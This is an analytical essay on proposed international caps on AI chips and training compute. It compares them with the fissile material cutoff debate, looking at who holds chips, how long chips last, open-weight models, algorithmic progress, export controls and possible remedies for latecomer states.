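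His second limit would cap a model's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents per system. A company with 500,000 could presumably run five systems and so keep most of the benefit of its chips. Aguirre wants to enforce the limits partly through the chips themselves, which can include features that cap their connections or require a regularly renewed licence. A regulator could switch off even an old model by refusing to renew the licence. As a first step, Keep the Future Human suggests that the US pause runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, with the option to lift the pause if other countries do not follow.

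The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues is harder to classify. Koopmanschap and Barten list its 10^25 FLOP ceiling as an outright ban, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. But the 2025 proposal itself gives that figure only as an example often used in other proposals, and crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. A ban would prevent newcomers from training a model like Grok 4, which took 50 times as much computation, whereas a scrutiny rule might let them do so with permission.

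None of the four has a general halt on new chips as its main measure. Koopmanschap and Barten find limits on chip production in only two of the eight sets of proposals, those of Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues. In MIRI's draft, the executive council may limit yearly production to a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on production as a fallback if governments cannot track new chips. They also considered destroying existing chips, which might leave a country needing a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, but decided the benefits of running current models outweighed the added safety.

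### Who holds the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide:

| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch could identify | 15.7 | 78% |
| Owners in China, not named | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, including smaller and unknown companies | 3.36 | 17% |

Companies, not governments, own most of the chips, so a limit would mostly restrict private firms, and a state's advantage would come largely from the chips its firms hold. If the count for China is roughly complete, the rest of the world has about 17 chips for every Chinese one. A halt on new chips at the time of that count would have preserved this ratio, giving Beijing a reason to object much like Pakistan's.

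China would have much less to complain about under a cap on the size of training runs. If its 1.12 million chips were as fast as H100s and formed a single cluster, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks. The chips actually vary in speed and are spread among many owners, but even a tenth of them could reach that total in about seven months. China could therefore still match the largest lawful run under a limit on runs larger than those used for current models, though the United States and others could run far more models at once.

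The lead in models also seems much smaller than the lead in chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and the next country after China would need perhaps a couple of years. They list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their treaty. A latecomer would see the same treaty as protecting that lead, because existing American models would stay in use. Both views are accurate, since the treaty would keep Washington from extending its lead and other states from overtaking it by training larger models.

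A halt on new chips would be easier to enforce than most limits because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Three firms produce the special memory the chips use. Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, unless the owner hides them, but a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and is inconspicuous from outside. Such a cluster could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 231 days. Some owners might therefore keep using their chips for forbidden training because no inspector knew about them.

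### What calls for a halt ask of existing systems

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The ban would cover systems that nobody has yet built. In 2026 MIRI renewed its call for an international agreement. Its short account of the treaty keeps the distinction between old models and new ones, and suggests how the United States and China might reach an agreement in stages.

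In the first stages, neither country would have to stop training or give up any hardware. They would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips, and warn each other of major training runs. Each would also disclose yearly what its most consequential AI systems can do and what hardware they use. Scher and colleagues specify that these disclosures would leave out the weights and algorithms, so the owner would keep the full advantage a model gives. The countries would negotiate binding limits later.

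The delay matters because the leading developers keep training larger models while governments talk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the computing used in the largest runs was growing four to five times a year. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP within about six months. Every known model was below 10^27 when *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre proposed it as a ceiling, but the leaders' models could be well above it by the time governments agreed. Aguirre's rule would require the owners to stop running those models. If the treaty banned only the training, the owners would keep them, and nobody else could lawfully make another.

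## How far the comparison between fissile material and AI computing holds

Pakistan's argument fits a halt on new AI chips fairly well, and a ceiling on the size of training runs less well. A country can keep a lead in plutonium for as long as it wants, but a lead in AI models has usually lasted months, because companies copy one another's models and better methods let a small run match an older, larger one. However, chips can run AI systems that help invent better AI, so the advantage from having more chips could also grow under a cap.

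### Pakistan's premises, applied to computing

MIRI compares its proposed agreement with the NPT, and cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries deal with a state that pursues forbidden technology. Applying Pakistan's premises to computing is a different analogy, which the researchers cited below may not accept. It gives this argument:

1. A limit on future chips or training runs leaves owners the chips and models they have.
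2. Owners can use them to produce more capable AI after the limit takes effect.
3. The leaders have much more of both.
4. A fixed gap would harm those behind.
5. The states proposing the limit would give up nothing.
6. Those behind would do better with no limit.

The first premise is true of most published proposals, though not of Aguirre's, which would also forbid running models above his ceiling. Whether the third is true depends on what one counts, as it did with India's plutonium. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google alone had roughly a quarter, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. The American lead in models is much smaller. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and that the gap has stayed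 between four and 14 months.

Whether a gap does harm depends on what people use AI for. For many routine tasks, cheaper models are fast and capable enough and can cost up to 50 times less, according to a Mozilla executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A country that wants AI for office work could accept being a year behind, but one that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks might not, because its systems would have to defend against the leader's.

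### Chips wear out on both sides

Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years. Estimates of how long AI chips last range from two years to well over six, partly because some writers count the time until a chip breaks and others the time until it is no longer worth running.

Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, half of a cluster would fail in a little over seven years without repairs or replacements. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, cites better survival rates from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95% of the graphics chips still worked after three years. After six years, over 90% still worked in the coolest positions and over 60% in the warmest. He traces the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most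 to a single anonymous interviewee. Newer chips draw more power, so they may fail faster than Titan's did.

If production of new chips halted, chip failures would not help a latecomer catch up. Failures take the same share of every cluster each year, so a tenfold lead stays tenfold, but the smaller owner needs longer to finish the same run and loses more of its chips along the way. Without failures, 10,000 H100s need 6.3 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If 9% fail each year, they need 9.7 years. For 100,000 H100s, the same failure rate adds only about a week to the 231 days. The larger owner can also spare more chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on a university system and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover failures.

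MIRI counts on ageing to weaken states that stay outside its agreement, since members would not sell them replacements.

Most chips lose their commercial value well before they break. Epoch AI measured how long after release each chip design was still used to train any of the ten largest models of the day. For the five designs it studied from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that the rental price of an H100 fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, and argues that an old chip becomes uneconomic when newer ones do far more work on the same electricity. Another critic, in Fortune (2026), also thought chips' real lives were much shorter than the five or six years that companies assume in their accounts. But analysts quoted in Fortune (2025) said that better software had made the five-year-old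 A100 two to three times faster, and that old chips were still good for answering users' queries. According to Hudson Labs, Amazon has cut the accounting life of its servers from six years to five, while Meta has lengthened its own to 5.5.

Chips age this way only because better ones keep coming. If governments halted production of new chips, an H100 would stay competitive until it broke, and whoever owned the most chips would keep their lead longer than they do now. A ceiling on training runs would instead let owners keep buying chips, so the leaders would have to buy new ones every few years to keep their lead. They have been able to afford this so far, and the five companies' share of the world's computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025.

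### Models that anyone can copy

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best of these open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The gap was about 8 points, similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

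Rivals can also imitate a model they cannot copy, either by working out how it was made or by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. According to SemiAnalysis, the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory introduces a new technique and closing when others reproduce it. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, Axios reported. Amodei may still have been right, because general benchmarks do not specifically measure cyber skill.

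India or France could start from a free AI model a few months behind the best, while a state that wants a plutonium stock has to build the plants. This difference matters most to smaller powers. Most open models come from Chinese developers, and *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) credits publishing openly with letting them work close to the frontier on limited computing. If they stopped publishing, states without their own developers would lose most of this benefit. A free model is also of limited use without chips to run it for millions of people, so a halt on new chips would still hold those states back.

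Under a limit on training compute, a latecomer could still run published models of any size, but it would need better methods to match the largest unpublished ones.

### What a capped training run can achieve

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Barnett examined whether a cap on computing would stop people from finding better methods. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in the main stage of training. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP and hardware speed of the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under caps of different sizes.

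About half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half would have fitted on eight H100 chips. The experiments for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. MIRI's draft would begin to require approval at 250 times that amount. Nine of the innovations made the same calculation run faster, so they needed almost no computing in total, although testing some of them took many chips at once.

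The FLOP used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median for 2028 would be 10^24 FLOP on roughly 1,000 H100s, so a cap would restrict research more in future. Barnett also counted only published experiments, not failed attempts or the work of closed laboratories. On the other hand, researchers with less computing would use it more carefully. His conclusion that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically seems sound for low caps in the past, but less certain for the next few years.

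Epoch's index shows how much better methods can do for a small run:

| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months, using about 1/86 as much computing for training. Epoch AI calls the Grok 4 figure speculative, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have trained its model on the output of stronger ones. Even if the gap in computing were ten times smaller, it would still show that a lead in training FLOP can disappear quickly. Better warhead designs can make up for a rival's lead in plutonium only if the designs stay secret, and even then only if the lead is no more than a few-fold.

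Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a mathematical reason to expect such leads to shrink. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They take a standard formula for the lowest loss that a run of *C* FLOP can reach:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^−0.155

No amount of computing removes the 1.7 in the loss, and the rest falls more and more slowly as *C* grows. The formula gives a loss of 1.90 at 10^24 FLOP and 1.78 at 5×10^26, so 500 times the computing lowers the loss by only about 0.12.

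They then compare a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget never changes. Both gain from cheaper chips and better methods. On their assumptions, the richer developer's advantage grows for a little over three years and then declines, even though its spending keeps rising. A halt on new chips would instead fix the ratio between the two sides' computing. If both sides had the same methods and those kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the same formula implies that the gap in loss would shrink by about 15% a year and halve in a little over four years.

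A small gap in loss does not clearly mean a small gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models at a given running cost have caught up with the overall leaders very quickly. Their data on models with similar training resources were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or growing. They are also unsure about models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, which can go beyond imitating human text. A slight edge may decide a contest, so a government worried about military uses has less reason to be reassured by the formula than a company selling office software.

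### Chips that do research

Stored plutonium does not produce more plutonium, but a breeder reactor like India's at Kalpakkam uses an old stock to make new material. That makes it the closest nuclear parallel to a cluster that runs AI researchers. A production cutoff would cover the breeder's output, but a limit on chips or training runs would not cover the ideas produced in a data centre unless it also restricted research, as MIRI's draft does.

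Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to do much of AI research could find more efficient methods quickly enough to make up for limits on hardware. In 2025 they cited independent experts whose median estimates for when such AI will arrive ranged from 2028 to 2033. If it arrives, the number of chips a company owns would determine how many artificial researchers it can run and how many experiments they can try. Companies with the most chips would have a large advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Much of the world's AI computing is held outside the top laboratories, Epoch AI notes, so other large owners could also use their chips for research.

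The companies' own measures are a weak guide to how close this is. Scher and colleagues mention that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial share of their code. That share is a poor measure of the pace of discovery, since a researcher who gets code faster may still have to wait for experiments, which have used more computing every year in Barnett's data. A company that sells AI also has a commercial reason to report a high number. Faster improvement in methods would be better evidence.

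Suppose such a rise happens for the leader alone, so that its methods improve sixfold a year and its rival's threefold, and that it starts with ten times as many chips. After five years its effective computing is 320 times its rival's. Yet on the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, the gap in loss would widen slightly at first and end up about a sixth smaller than at the start. So faster progress along the present path might not lock anyone out. The greater danger for a latecomer is that a company makes a discovery that changes the path and keeps it secret.

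Secrecy would matter more than it has so far, because the leaders can already use what others publish. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect the largest cloud companies to adopt any useful new training method quickly and to keep their advantage in chips. The leaders would benefit from a latecomer's published discoveries without having to publish their own.

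### Who objects to a cap

The leaders in AI would have to give something up, so Pakistan's charge that the treaty is "cost-free" for its sponsors does not apply to limits on AI computing. A fissile material cutoff would not close any plants in the United States, Russia, France or Britain, which have already stopped producing for weapons, whereas American AI companies are still racing. Besides the loss of the American lead, Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets. A ceiling above anything a company expected to train soon would demand little, but the ceiling in the draft agreement is far below existing models.

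MIRI acknowledges that countries ahead in AI may refuse to pause if they expect less cautious ones to continue and overtake them. It proposes denying chips to countries that don't join, punishing them economically and, in the extreme case, disrupting or destroying their projects. To those countries, this would look much harsher than a production cutoff, which would leave a state that refused to sign free to keep producing fissile material.

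Smaller countries have a different reason to hesitate. MIRI expects them to find monitoring expensive relative to the size of their economies, and suggests that the United States, China and other rich members pay for much of it and offer technical help. That would address the cost but would not give small countries a vote. The draft does allow the executive council to grow beyond its first two members.

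Some developers of open models object to concentration itself. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research train models on computers scattered around the world, partly to counterbalance the largest companies, according to Kryś and colleagues. They are trying to counter those companies, not a treaty, but MIRI's rules would affect them severely because their method pools chips outside large, easily inspected sites. Scher and colleagues respond to worries about power by arguing that, without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence.

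Whether latecomers would do better without a cap depends on whether the lead is in computing or in models. The five large American owners had about 1.7 times as much computing as everybody else in early 2024 and about 2.4 times as much at the end of 2025. A halt on new chips in early 2024 would have kept that gap from growing, just as a cutoff would help Pakistan against an India that produced fissile material faster. The lead in models has not clearly widened, so a latecomer there might reasonably prefer to keep competing without a cap.

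MIRI's main argument for a cap also has no counterpart in South Asia. An Indian warhead threatens Pakistan only if India uses it, whereas MIRI fears AI that would kill people everywhere, including in the country that built it. A state that shares this fear gains from a cap even if it stays behind permanently, but one that thinks the danger is exaggerated would consider only where the cap leaves it relative to other states.

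### Export controls as a counterpart of the nuclear waiver

American-led export controls restrict which countries can buy advanced AI chips, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules restrict nuclear exports. India received a waiver from those rules in 2008, but Pakistan did not. In both cases a few suppliers decide who may buy, and a country they refuse has to rely on its own industry.

Akram's complaint that imported uranium frees India's own for bombs would also apply to AI chips. A favoured state could use imported chips to serve its hospitals and banks, and move its home-made ones to training. The effect would be more direct than with uranium, because the state could also train AI on the imported chips unless inspectors monitored their use.

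Experts disagree about how much the controls achieve. Barnett thinks they are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for that. Kryś and colleagues think the controls still matter, because the owners of the most chips will keep building the most advanced systems. Both can be right, since finding a method takes far fewer chips than using it at full scale.

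Export controls could make a latecomer suspicious of a cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that an international agreement might be unnecessary if strong export controls and security preserved the American lead. It also notes that the controls make an agreement easier to verify by concentrating chips in fewer countries. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington would seek a treaty only after the controls had preserved its lead or had failed to.

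Akram offered in 2011 to start talks in return for a waiver. China might similarly ask for an end to the chip controls in return for accepting a cap, though that is a guess. The concession would be worth a lot under a ceiling on training runs, because China could buy chips and reach the ceiling as fast as anyone. It would be nearly worthless under a halt on new chips, unless the halt allowed some catch-up purchases. Washington could not easily get the chips back. MIRI's draft would require a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its clusters, but only a state that still respected the agreement would comply.

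### Remedies modelled on the proposals for existing stocks

The proposals for bringing existing plutonium and highly enriched uranium into a treaty suggest five ways to soften a cap on computing. Each has a drawback, and most would work better in combination.

Scher and colleagues reject a system that tracks only new chips. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also reject voluntary submission, which Podvig favours for fissile material, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Remote checks built into the chips need better protection against tampering, and most of the verification methods they review need years of development. Monitoring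 would cost money and reduce commercial secrecy. Counting chips would not reduce anybody's lead unless owners also sold or scrapped some, and their customers would then lose services they already use.

**Limiting use as well as purchase.** The nuclear rule "once civilian, forever civilian" could become a rule that chips set aside for running models may never train them. To enforce it, Scher and Thiergart describe keeping fast connections within small groups of chips, such as 128, and slowing the connections between groups. The chips could still answer questions in text but could not efficiently join a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing technology. But Kryś and colleagues report that new training methods can cut the traffic between groups by a factor of up to 500, so the limit would have to be very tight. It also would not stop AI systems from doing research, because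 they do it by running models. Stopping that would require inspectors to know what people were asking the models to do, which is far more intrusive.

MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's clusters for beneficial applications. This is the easiest way to give a latecomer some of what the leaders have, and it doesn't spread model weights. But the host could withdraw access in a dispute, so a state that relied on it would be in much the same position as one that buys all its reactor fuel from a rival.

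Pakistan wants a fissile material treaty to lapse unless every party agrees to renew it. Scher and colleagues would rather tie the end of limits on AI computing to conditions than to a date. One condition is a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, which they expect to take perhaps decades. A fixed date would assure latecomers that the limits were temporary, but it would also give everyone a reason to prepare for their end, and the owner with the most chips would probably win the race that followed.

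A treaty could give each latecomer a catch-up allowance of one inspected run as large as the biggest that the leaders completed before the treaty took effect. Matching Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s three years, or a shared cluster of 100,000 about four months. The allowance would defeat the purpose of a ceiling that governments had chosen for safety. It would also have to shrink over time, because if methods improved threefold a year, a run three years after the treaty took effect would achieve as much as one 27 times as large at the start.

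Leading companies could instead share copies of their existing models. Unlike a state that gives away plutonium, a company that shares its model weights still has them. Sharing would also not make the world's most capable model any more capable. However, the companies would be giving away much of what their customers pay for, and each new holder would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.
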